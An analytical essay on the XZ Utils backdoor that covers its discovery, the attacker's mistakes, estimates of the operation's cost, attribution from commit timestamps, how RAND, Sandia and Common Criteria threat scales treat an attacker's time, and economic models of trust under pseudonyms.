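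On 29 February a contributor to systemd proposed that its library should stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have closed the route into OpenSSH.

By 4 March, people testing Red Hat's distributions were seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started. According to Freund, the backdoor was written for a different arrangement of memory from the one used in some configurations. Jones also saw the errors in his own projects, and he and his colleagues reported them to Jia Tan.

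The systemd developers accepted the proposal on 5 March, the day version 5.6.0 entered Debian's testing edition. Jia Tan fixed the unintentional ifunc bug that same day. On 8 March he published a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls a misdirection. He actually fixed the errors on 9 March by replacing the two test files. He said he had made the originals from random data on his machine and wanted versions he could reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours.

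Debian did not take the new version until 27 March, after Hans Jansen and the other unknown accounts had requested it. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to copy it from Debian. Freund reported the backdoor to Debian's security team the same day.

### Whether systemd forced the pace

Some people think the systemd change made the attacker hurry. *Identifying dependencies used via dlopen()* (Alden, 2024) reports speculation that Jia Tan would otherwise have waited until the backdoor was more robust. Cox attributes a similar suggestion to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. This inference is based on dates that support only part of it.

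Version 5.6.0 came out five days before the proposal, so the proposal itself can't have prompted the release. Developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, and an attacker whose plan depended on systemd had good reason to follow their discussions. But Przymus and Durieux date the first preparatory change in XZ Utils to 22 January, around the same time as those mentions or earlier. The stable releases due that spring are enough to explain why Jia Tan published in February.

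The proposal could have influenced Jia Tan's actions in March. Cox describes a race to get the backdoor into distributions before they adopted the new systemd. However, Jia Tan had begun pressing Fedora two days before the proposal, and would have needed to fix the Valgrind errors quickly in any case.

The change made further waiting riskier for the attacker. It existed only in systemd's development code, so the releases planned for April would probably still have loaded liblzma, while later ones would not. If the backdoor had missed those releases, Jia Tan might have had to find another way into OpenSSH after more than two years of work. The systemd developers didn't know their change had this effect. They wanted to make small disk images easier to build. After the disclosure, a reader of LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) was about to thank one of them for the quick response, then noticed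 that the change was already a month old.

### How Freund found it

Freund (2024) explained in a comment on the LWN news site that he was measuring very small differences in the speed of PostgreSQL, the database he helps develop, and wanted his machine to be as quiet as possible. He saw that OpenSSH processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, although the login attempts behind them were failing at once because of wrong usernames. He denied the common story that he had noticed a half-second delay while logging in.

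He ran a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It traced the time to liblzma but could not identify the function responsible, which made him suspicious. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, his automated PostgreSQL tests had triggered an odd Valgrind error. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences."

Freund measured the delay by trying to log in with a username that did not exist. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse the login without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor spent most of the extra time searching the tables of function names in memory. On the mailing list where Freund had published his warning, Matt Johnston pointed out that OpenSSH starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection, which is why the delay recurred with every attempt.

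Freund at first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package. When he found the altered file in the project's own tarballs, he decided not to report it to XZ Utils. He reasoned that the person responsible had either taken part or suffered a severe break-in, and a break-in seemed less likely because that person had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. His decision was sensible because the project's address for reports still reached Jia Tan. That month, Jia Tan had wanted to keep a 90-day period for handling security bugs, while Collin thought 21 to 30 days would be enough.

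Freund said in the disclosure that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He wrote on Mastodon that he had found the problem "accidentally".

### How long and how far it had spread

The backdoor was public for 34 days, from the release of version 5.6.0 on 24 February to the disclosure on 29 March. Version 5.6.1, in which Jia Tan fixed the Valgrind errors, was public for 20 of those days. Users of Debian unstable could install a backdoored version for 31 days, from 26 February until Debian reverted to older code on 28 March, but 5.6.1 was available to them for only about the last day.

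Linux Compatible, a news site, lists notices from Debian testing, Fedora 40 and Rawhide, Kali, Arch and Gentoo. A notice did not always mean a machine was vulnerable. Arch had been building from the bad tarball, but Arch packages do not meet the build script's conditions, and neither Arch nor Gentoo modifies OpenSSH to load the systemd library. The machines most clearly at risk ran recent development editions of Debian and related distributions and accepted SSH connections from the internet.

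These included machines that developers use to build software for other people, so the cleanup went further than replacing one library. Debian stopped its automatic builds on 30 March to reinstall the build machines from its stable edition. Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor* says that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, took precautions because it could not be sure before a release deadline that the backdoor hadn't affected other packages. Collin published clean versions of XZ Utils on 29 May. In August 2025 researchers at the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a site where developers download ready-made systems. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, calling them historical artefacts.

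### Luck and the attacker's mistakes

Freund found the backdoor partly by luck, because he happened to be running a development edition, measuring something delicate and testing with Valgrind while somebody, probably an automated scanner, kept trying wrong usernames on his machine. The attacker had also left flaws for him to find. A test with Valgrind before the release would probably have exposed the memory errors, and the backdoor used a conspicuous half second of processor time for each connection. One of the checks that Jia Tan added in version 5.6.1 had no effect because of two missing spaces.

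The effort to hide may even have caused some of the slowness. Kaspersky's researchers found that the program did not contain the names of the functions it needed. Those names would have looked suspicious, so it recognised the functions by looking up each name it met in a compact coded structure. These lookups would have added work to the search that Freund noticed.

People at Red Hat had seen part of the evidence more than three weeks before the disclosure. As developers normally do with an odd error in someone else's library, they asked its maintainer, who gave them a plausible explanation and a new release. "They abused our trust," Jones wrote. The trust that Jia Tan had spent two years building protected the backdoor even after it began to malfunction, since a stranger's code would probably not have got the same benefit of the doubt.

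The delay would have been more obvious on busy servers, so someone would probably have investigated it eventually. Freund's luck mattered mainly because he found the backdoor before the April releases. On Mastodon he predicted many more such attacks, "in all likelihood with more success in some cases".

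## Cost and attribution: what the operation took and who could have run it

Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost, but much of the work left dated records that can be used to estimate the labour and its cost. This estimate covers the roughly 2.4 years from Jia Tan's first patch to the disclosure and leaves out any earlier planning.

### Pricing the labour

The operation needed an engineer to act as Jia Tan, writing patches, reviewing other people's code, answering mail and preparing releases. It also needed a specialist, possibly the same person, to write and test the backdoor.

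There is more evidence about the first job. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, a message to a security mailing list, counted 690 commits with Jia Tan as their author. The count includes some changes twice because the developers copied them to a second branch of the code. At an hour per commit, which is too long for a corrected typo and too short for a new set of tests, the work would have taken 690 hours, or 16% of a full-time job over the period (at 1,800 hours a year). Mail, chat and reviews leave no commits, so the real share may have been higher.

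Bachmeyer (2024), replying in the same thread, found that about 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell within the same five hours of the day. Five hours is roughly 60% of a working day, which gives an upper estimate of the time spent. The true figure could be higher, because a commit records when someone finished a piece of work, not when they started it.

No comparable record exists for the backdoor. The estimate assumes three months of a specialist's time in the low case, nine months in the middle case and two years in the high case.

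Pay is also mostly guesswork. The closest documented figure comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of prices from court records, leaks and news reports. In 2014 Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, agreed to pay a developer in Singapore about $60,000 a year to write exploits (code that makes use of software flaws). The low case applies that rate to both jobs. The other rates are assumptions about an employer's total cost, including overheads.

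| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's share of full-time work (assumed) | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Engineer's cost per year (assumed) | $60,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Specialist's time (assumed) | 3 months | 9 months | 2 years |
| Specialist's cost per year (assumed) | $60,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Running the persona for 2.4 years | $14,000 | $60,000 | $288,000 |
| Building the backdoor | $15,000 | $150,000 | $800,000 |
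| **Total** | **about $30,000** | **about $210,000** | **about $1.1 million** |

The lowest total combines all the lowest cost assumptions and the highest combines all the highest, so both are less likely than something in between. The specialist's time affects the total most. Changing it alone from three months to two years raises the middle total from $110,000 to $460,000, while changing the engineer's share from 10% to 60% raises it only from $174,000 to $294,000.

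The part of the operation that required patience was therefore fairly cheap. In the middle case, another year of posing as Jia Tan would have added $25,000, less than the cost of two months of the specialist's time. The other personas sent so few messages that they hardly affect the total.

There seems to be no published dollar estimate to check this against, but two LWN readers argued about the staffing. One, tzafrir, imagined a "star" programmer and some colleagues working part-time for several years, and thought a medium-sized black-hat company (one that sells break-ins) could manage it. The high case of about three and a half person-years fits that description. The other, khim (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, answered the question of cost with "Three years."

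The two answers measure different resources, and the difference is clearest in hours per week. The low case averages about 7 hours a week over the whole period, and the middle case about 19. One person with the right skills and no budget could have done the first in spare evenings and the second alongside a part-time job. The high case, at 49 hours a week, would have needed at least two people.

### What the same access would cost to buy

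An attacker with money might instead have bought a zero-day that gave remote control of Linux servers. Security Affairs' *Zerodium offers up to $500,000 for Linux Zero-Day exploits* lists offers of $50,000 to $500,000 from Zerodium, a broker that buys such flaws, for ones that let an attacker run commands on Linux remotely. Zerodium usually offers $100,000 for flaws in the website software WordPress and in several server control panels, according to SecurityWeek. Criminal sellers ask for similar amounts. In May 2026, one wanted $200,000 for a way into Microsoft's Exchange mail server without logging in, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026).

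None of these prices is for OpenSSH itself. It is so widely used and so closely examined that a flaw letting strangers in would probably sell for close to the top of Zerodium's range.

Offers and asking prices can differ from actual sale prices, however. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts what brokers have paid at 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, which here would be $150,000 to $350,000. The best recent evidence comes from the criminal case against Peter Williams, a former general manager at the American exploit developer Trenchant. He sold eight of its exploits to a Russian broker for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. Because he had stolen them, he may have accepted less than Trenchant would have. A customer would also pay the broker's commission, which several people in the trade put at around 15% to 17%.

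The middle estimate of $210,000 falls inside this range, so an attacker who paid normal salaries might not have saved money by waiting. Waiting would have saved money at the low estimate, which is about a fifth of the price of the cheapest comparable purchase, or if the attacker paid no salaries.

Patience also gave the attacker an alternative to buying an exploit. A flaw in OpenSSH can be bought only if someone has found one, and brokers choose their customers. Zerodium said that its customers were government organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. An attacker without such connections could still write patches for a compression library.

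### What the comparison leaves out

Someone who buys a working exploit can use it the same day on servers that are already running. Jia Tan worked for more than two years before having a backdoor to use, then lost it when it was discovered.

The cost of a successful attempt should include the failed ones. Many would fail cheaply, because an attacker can put off most of the specialist's work until the persona has access. In the middle case, the eighteen months that Jia Tan took to gain control of releases cost about $37,500. If nine attempts out of ten ended at that point, the tenth would bring the total to about $550,000, more than Zerodium's highest offer for Linux. The nine-in-ten failure rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often such attempts fail. The total also assumes that the tenth attempt succeeds, whereas the XZ operation failed after the attacker had paid for everything.

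Only the holder of the private key could use the XZ backdoor, whereas the seller of a software flaw can sell it again and other researchers can find it. Buyers in this market also pay for exclusivity. Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $45,000 for flaws in Adobe's Flash software that the seller could still sell to others, and $80,500 for sole rights to one in Adobe Reader.

It is hard to predict how long either kind of access would last. *SplitSSHell* (Tokarev, 2026) describes a flaw that was in OpenSSH from version 5.6, released in 2010, until the developers fixed it in version 10.3. It was less powerful than the XZ backdoor because the attacker needed a valid certificate and a server configured in a particular way. An early buyer could have used the flaw for fifteen years, but someone who bought it in early 2026 would have had only a few weeks. The backdoor might also have lasted fifteen years,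 or only until an administrator investigated slow logins.

The largest omission is reach, since ordinary updates would have carried the backdoor to new Debian, Fedora and Red Hat systems whose OpenSSH loaded liblzma. By contrast, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Linux 0-day Vulnerability* (2026) records a seller asking $170,000 in May 2026 for a flaw that works on many Linux distributions but only helps an intruder already on the machine. An attacker who wanted a single server would have done better to buy an exploit, but there was no obvious equivalent on sale for one who wanted a large share of the world's Linux servers and could wait for them to update.

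### Clocks and calendars

As of December 2026, no government has publicly charged or sanctioned anyone over the backdoor, or formally blamed another country for it. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) thinks the operator may never be identified. Most of the known clues come from the times of Jia Tan's commits.

Every commit has an author date, when the change was written, and a committer date, when it was entered into the repository. Each date includes a time zone, which the version-control software takes from the computer's settings. Colomar found that 676 of Jia Tan's 690 author dates used UTC+8, which is eight hours ahead of the world's reference time and is used in China, the Philippines, Western Australia and elsewhere. Ten used UTC+3, all in summer, and four used UTC+2, all in winter.

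That pattern fits a country east of central Europe that observes daylight saving time. Colomar suggested Israel, mainly because he thought it had more of a record of such operations than the other candidates. He believed Jia Tan lived in China and occasionally travelled to an intelligence agency for special work.

Finland, Collin's country, fits the pattern too. The developer Joey Hess pointed out that Collin was the committer of many of these changes, and that they looked like patches he had received by email and applied on his own machine, which would have given them his time zone. Colomar partly conceded this. Automatic searches for suspicious contributors, such as the one in defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, have the same problem. That search treats Jia Tan's rapid changes of time zone as a warning sign, but a maintainer's clock can produce the same changes in an honest contributor's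 record.

Four committer dates in UTC+2 are harder to explain that way. Jia Tan is the listed committer for all four, and they fall between 29 February and 5 March 2024, when the attacker was hurrying to fix the backdoor. On 4 March, Jia Tan's commits switched from UTC+8 to UTC+2 and back within an hour and a half. Nobody can travel that far in that time, so Colomar thought that several people were using the account. One person with two computers, or one who sometimes forgot to change a setting, would leave the same record.

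Bachmeyer ignored the commits' time zones and looked only at when they were made in UTC. The five busy hours he found began at noon. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger had argued in an early analysis that Jia Tan lived in eastern European time, but there these hours run from mid-afternoon into the evening. In China they run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., which Bachmeyer considered unlikely office hours, although they would suit someone with a day job. The hours begin at 9 a.m. only in a zone that covers parts of South America and some Atlantic islands, which he thought an improbable base. He also rejected the Israeli theory, because Jia Tan often worked on what he took to be Friday nights and Saturdays but seldom on Sundays. He warned that he was not yet fully confident in the analysis.

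Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) considers whether Jia Tan worked in the eastern United States, where noon UTC is 8 a.m. in summer. An American office worker's commits would have shifted by an hour in UTC when the clocks changed, but Jia Tan's did not. The same column notes that the commits for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and for the supposed Valgrind fix came at unusual hours. This might mean that a second programmer had taken over, though one programmer working late in an emergency could also explain it.

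Jia Tan's holidays are weak evidence against a Chinese origin. *Az XZ Utils backdoor elemzése* (2026), an analysis by Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (Nemzeti Kiberbiztonsági Intézet), reports that he worked through Chinese New Year but not at Christmas. However, a contributor might also stop at Christmas because the only person who could merge his patches was on holiday.

All of this evidence depends on times and time zones that anyone can change before publishing a commit. The mailing list's moderator made this point when he let Colomar's message through, and he doubted that knowing Jia Tan's country would help anyone protect other projects. The commit times fit several countries, and an attacker careful enough to maintain a persona for two years could have chosen those times deliberately.

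### The case for a state

In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier blames a major state because the work took years, the code was very well hidden and the backdoor would have given its owner enormous power. The Hungarian analysis similarly argues that years of patient work are more typical of state-sponsored groups than of individuals or criminals who want money. It names three groups that analysts suspect, China's APT41, North Korea's Lazarus and Russia's APT29. These groups come from different countries and no trace ties any of them to Jia Tan, which suggests that the analysts are reasoning from what the groups can do.

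The attack's method has also led people to suspect APT29. sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* compares the XZ attack with that group's compromise of SolarWinds, an American software company, because both attackers inserted their code while the software was being built. Researchers had published detailed accounts of the SolarWinds attack months before Jia Tan's first patch, so anyone could have learned the method from them.

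The people behind the personas were careful, but not necessarily well resourced. The personas' email addresses were missing even from lists of stolen accounts, and Jia Tan disappeared after the disclosure without answering anyone. The Intercept contrasts the personas with a leaked document from the defence contractor HBGary Federal, which describes giving invented people an elaborate online past. Jia Tan and Jigar Kumar had no such past, perhaps because a state agency judged it unnecessary or because a small group didn't have time to create one.

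khim's argument is better because it concerns motive. Sellers on the black market want flaws that they can sell to many buyers, and the price falls once a flaw becomes known. A backdoor that took years to plant is worth most to somebody who keeps it secret and uses it again and again, or who has a target that will still matter years later. khim concluded that only an intelligence agency fits.

### The case for somebody smaller

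One reply to khim is that each signed command worked on only one server, so the backdoor's owner could have sold access one server at a time without giving any buyer the key or the details. Governments do buy access this way. Leaked records of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for a single email inbox and $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Four sales at $55,000 would have covered the middle estimate. But a private company would still have had to pay its staff for more than two years without knowing whether it would ever have anything to sell.

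One person working alone is less likely, though the hours don't rule it out. They would have needed to be good at deceiving people, at maintaining a library and at the obscure parts of Linux that the backdoor used. The changes of time zone, the odd hours in 2024 and the apparent shift in Jia Tan's writing style hint at more than one author, but each has another possible explanation. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who goes by one name, told The Intercept soon after the discovery that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible.

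A state service or a contractor working for one seems most likely to have run the operation. Such an organisation could pay people for years without results, and it would have had the most use for the backdoor. This is a judgement about motive, and no physical or financial evidence supports it.

### What an unknown author does to the argument

Much of the argument that a state ran the operation assumes that only states are this patient, so it would be circular to cite XZ Utils as proof that patient attackers are states. Nor can the attack show whether patience varies independently of an attacker's other resources, because we don't know who ran it. Two people with day jobs would be an example of patience without money, while a state would be one more example of a patient attacker that also has money and skill.

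The estimate of the work involved does not depend much on who the author was. The attack needed between 0.5 and 3.5 person-years of work, some of it expert, spread over 2.4 years. A state agency may have spent far more on managers, reviews and abandoned plans, but the backdoor did not require them. If a state did run the operation, the small amount of work it needed shows that attackers with fewer resources could do the same, though not that any of them would be willing to spend two years on it.

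## Threat scales: whether time gets its own measure

Threat scales, which security analysts use to rank or score attackers, differ in how they treat time. RAND's scale ties time to money and staff. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, gives it a separate column. Evaluators who use the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, count time as a sign that an attack is difficult.

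### RAND's five classes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to help AI companies work out how much security they need against different attackers. The classification, developed after consulting experts, deliberately simplifies differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target into a single scale. By definition, each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it.

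| Class | Typical operation | People | Duration | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional effort | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-level institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
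| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The figures are points of comparison, so an operation belongs in a class if it is about as capable as the one described, or somewhat less so. OC3 also covers insiders, who have far less money and skill but already have access.

Duration and budget rise at every step, and staff numbers rise at every step after OC2. The budgets are also close to the cost of employing everyone for the whole period. In OC4, $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for a year. If "several weeks" means four, "several months" means six and "years" means five, the rates for OC2, OC3 and OC5 fall between $130,000 and $200,000 per person per year. Nevo and colleagues do not explain their figures this way, and a real budget would include equipment. Still, the figures fit operations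 in which everyone works full-time throughout, so a long operation has to be expensive. The XZ operation, by contrast, may have needed as little as seven hours of work a week.

RAND has since used the same classes to study a different problem, how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to assess attackers' capacities, added six kinds of attack and wrote new security measures, but reprinted the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged.

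### Sandia's column for time

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) proposes a matrix meant to let intelligence agencies warn power companies about an attacker without naming it or revealing secrets. The matrix describes a hostile group by six attributes, but has seven columns because it divides Knowledge into cyber and kinetic (physical).

In this matrix, time is how long a group can dedicate to planning, developing and deploying its methods before an attack. It has four grades, from "Days to Weeks" to "Years to Decades". A group in the second-highest grade, "Months to Years", can spend several years on an objective.

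| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to Decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to Decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to Years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to Months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
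| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to Months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to Months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to Years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to Weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Duggan and colleagues class Time, Stealth and Intensity (how much a group will risk for its goal) as forms of commitment, and people, knowledge and access as resources. A group with high Stealth and a long Time has something close to patience as defined here, although Time also includes any months spent writing code.

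On the eight-level scale, a level 7 group can spend longer on an attack than the more dangerous groups at levels 4 to 6, even though it has little knowledge and no way to place a member inside a restricted system. RAND's scale can't represent such a group, because any class that allows more time must also allow at least as much of everything else.

Duggan and colleagues say no two attributes have any inherent dependency, but they then list several dependencies. For example, more technical personnel must come with greater intensity, knowledge and access, and groups with personnel in the "Ones" never have high knowledge. None of these dependencies involves Time, so it is closer to independent than most of the other columns.

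Level 7 is only weak evidence that patient attackers with few resources exist. Duggan and colleagues based the matrix on professional judgement, without quantitative data. Their real examples of low-level threats are vandals and thieves who shot at power-line towers in Oregon, stole cable in Nevada and felled trees onto power lines in West Virginia, none of which obviously took long to plan. Level 7 also breaks one of their own rules, since it has more people than level 6 but less knowledge. A misprint seems unlikely, because the same row appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), slides for teams that test defences by playing the attacker.

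The slides also mention that an attacker, however patient, may have only months because the technology keeps changing. Jia Tan faced this limit when the systemd developers decided to stop loading liblzma.

The matrix has no column for money. Duggan and colleagues treat funding as a multiplier, which can strengthen other attributes but does not change a group's level. One reason they give is that the value of currency changes over time. They add that buying knowledge or access from outsiders can make a group easier to detect. An attacker who waits instead of buying avoids that risk but has more time to make a mistake.

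### Time as difficulty in the Common Criteria

Evaluators who apply the Common Criteria look for ways to break a product and estimate the "attack potential" each would require. To make this estimate under the 2022 edition of the evaluation method, Common Criteria (2022), they add up points for five factors. One factor is elapsed time, the total time an attacker needs to identify a possible weakness, develop an attack and carry it out.

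| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
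| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. An attack with a higher total counts less against the product because fewer attackers should be able to carry it out.

Elapsed time can contribute more points than any other factor. An attack that takes an amateur seven months with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access scores 19. An attack on the same product that takes experts in several fields a day with several kinds of custom-made equipment scores 17. Both scores are Moderate, but the amateur's attack counts as harder and is one point short of High.

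Counting time this way makes sense in a testing laboratory, where an attack that takes six months usually means six months of skilled work. Long access to a product also increases the risk that someone will notice, which evaluators score separately under "window of opportunity". But much of the XZ operation was waiting, and in the middle cost estimate, another year of posing as Jia Tan cost only $25,000. Evaluators give the same points for elapsed time whether the attacker is a criminal who needs money this month or an agency that can wait ten years.

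The method allows for some of this. Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but warns that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, and the points table has no row for motivation. It also says that the factors can partly replace one another, with expertise or equipment substituting for time. If an attacker instead waits because skill or equipment is scarce, the attack gets more points for time and fewer for the other factors. An attacker who loses little by waiting will prefer that exchange even when it raises the total.

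The weights are matters of judgement, and smartcard evaluators give time much less. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scores devising an attack separately from repeating it on another card. Taking more than a month earns 5 points for devising the attack and 8 for repeating it, or 6 and 10 in exceptional cases where the analysis justifies an estimate of over four months. Time can therefore contribute at most 16 points. According to a table from GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards organisation for secure chips, a card must withstand attacks of up to 30 points to count as resistant to High attack potential.

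ENISA also asks how long the target will stay valuable. If a bank cancels the keys on a lost card within days, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still succeed. When evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, because card issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time. This is a better way to account for time, since evaluators can more easily find out how long a key will last than what an unknown attacker gives up by waiting.

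### Placing the XZ operation

Suppose three people ran the operation part-time for 2.4 years at a cost of $210,000, the middle estimate. On RAND's scale, the budget puts it in OC3 and the number of people puts it between OC2 and OC3, but its duration exceeds the one year allowed in OC4 and belongs in OC5. An OC3 team of ten working for six months could supply five person-years of labour, more than even the high estimate for XZ, but it would have stopped long before Jia Tan's work was finished. OC3 also covers insiders, but that part fits this case poorly, because Jia Tan became an insider at XZ Utils and remained a stranger to the organisations whose servers the backdoor would have opened.

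Nevo and colleagues also estimated how likely each class is to succeed with particular kinds of attack on an average technology company, and the XZ operation resembles several of them:

| Kind of attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting code that the target builds into its own software | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a backdoor in an access-control system | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |
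| Getting a chosen candidate into the target organisation | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

XZ was well within the reach of OC3 when classed as an attack through a dependency, but would have been difficult even for OC5 when classed as a backdoor in a login service. These estimates are rough averages, and the experts disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks and human infiltration. The estimates also combine an attacker's ability with its willingness to go ahead, so they don't distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of patience.

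Sandia's matrix requires more assumptions because it describes the whole group, not just one operation. The three people would rate "Ones" for personnel, "Months to Years" for Time, and high for Stealth and cyber knowledge. Their Access would also be high, since Jia Tan could change the code and publish releases. Their Intensity and kinetic knowledge are unknown, so they are assumed here to be medium and low, respectively.

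Levels 1, 3, 4 and 7 each match this profile in three of the seven columns, and no level matches it in more. Duggan and colleagues expected some groups to fit badly and told analysts to choose the most similar row. If similarity is measured by counting the steps between grades, that row is level 4, which is four steps away. But a level 4 group can spend only weeks to months on an attack, so an analyst who followed the advice would discard the most unusual fact about the operation, which is how long it took. The profile also breaks the rule that groups with personnel in the "Ones" never have high knowledge.

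The poor fit in Sandia's matrix depends on the assumption that few people were involved. A state team with tens of technical staff, high Intensity and medium kinetic knowledge would be only two steps from level 3, whose Time is "Months to Years".

The Common Criteria method is for weaknesses in a finished product, but Jia Tan created a weakness, so a score for XZ can only illustrate how the points work. An expert with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 6, and more than six months of elapsed time adds 19. The total of 25 is Beyond High, so a product could pass the most demanding evaluation and still be open to such an attack. Without the points for time, the same attack would be Basic. If an evaluator counted only the three months of specialist work in the low cost estimate, it would score 16, or Moderate.

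### The case for a single scale

Nevo and colleagues know that their scale leaves things out. They describe the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and tell readers to find the one that "best fits" an operation and adapt their security where the details differ. They argue that AI companies and policymakers need to rank attackers by capability so that they can match stronger security to more capable models. A scheme with separate grades for money, staff, skill, access and time would describe attackers better, but it would produce hundreds of combinations, too many to write a security plan for each.

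Sandia's researchers reached a similar view after comparing their matrix with Cyber Prep, a method from the research organisation MITRE that grades capability, intent and targeting separately. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues conceded in *Cyber Threat Metrics* (2012) that the matrix's eight levels lack some of Cyber Prep's "high-low mixes", such as high capability with low intent. But they thought a short list would often be an advantage because an analyst only has to find the closest level, which would probably be adequate in most cases.

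A better reason to keep time and resources together is that long-term secrecy may require an institution. Someone has to keep paying for work that produces nothing, replace people who leave and stop a new manager from cancelling the project. Organisations that can do this for years also tend to have plenty of staff and money. If nearly all patient attackers are like that, RAND loses little by listing "years" only in its top class.

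This argument is weaker if the XZ operation was small, as it may have been. One person working seven hours a week needs no payroll and has no manager. Collin had maintained XZ Utils for more than a decade as an unpaid hobby, so an individual can keep up this kind of work. Deceiving people for that long is probably harder than helping them, but a secret is easier to keep when only one or two people know it. Other incidents are a better test of whether patience and resources usually go together.

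The XZ case shows that an operation on an OC3 budget can last as long as an OC5 operation. Analysts lose information when they give such an operation a single class, but they could keep it by writing the duration beside the class, as in "OC3, over several years", which is the kind of adaptation that Nevo and colleagues invite. The case does not establish that any criminal group or individual would wait so long.

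The difference matters most to an AI laboratory that plans for OC3 or OC4. Its security staff might assume that an attacker who has done nothing suspicious for a year has given up or was never there. A laboratory that plans for OC5 already has to expect attackers who wait for years, although it may assume that such an attack involves a thousand people.

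## Economic models: when waiting pays an attacker

An attacker who spends two years on a persona is making an investment, with the work up front and any reward at the end. Economists have long studied how strangers earn trust and when they gain by betraying it, and their models help explain who would find such an investment worthwhile.

### Cheap names and earned trust

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied places where anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. If names are permanent, the other players can punish a cheat at the next meeting, so cheating brings no net gain. If names are free, the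 cheat returns as a newcomer.

The remedy is to treat all newcomers badly. Under a strategy called "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. A player who cheats and starts again under a new name then loses more than they gained by cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. They give the real example of eBay, where a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but send them to an established buyer at once.

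In open source, newcomers earn trust through months of useful patches and slow reviews. Jia Tan did this work, and Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, benefited from it. A maintainer has little reason to refuse such help, whoever offers it.

Dues are much better at deterring people who would cheat repeatedly for small gains than someone who plans to cheat once for a very large gain. Friedman and Resnick excluded the second case by assuming that players do not know when they will leave the game, and noted that players who chose when to leave might cheat just before they left. They also found that charging money for each name often shuts out some honest players without deterring the richest cheats. A long wait has a similar weakness, since it discourages honest people who are short of time more than it discourages a patient attacker.

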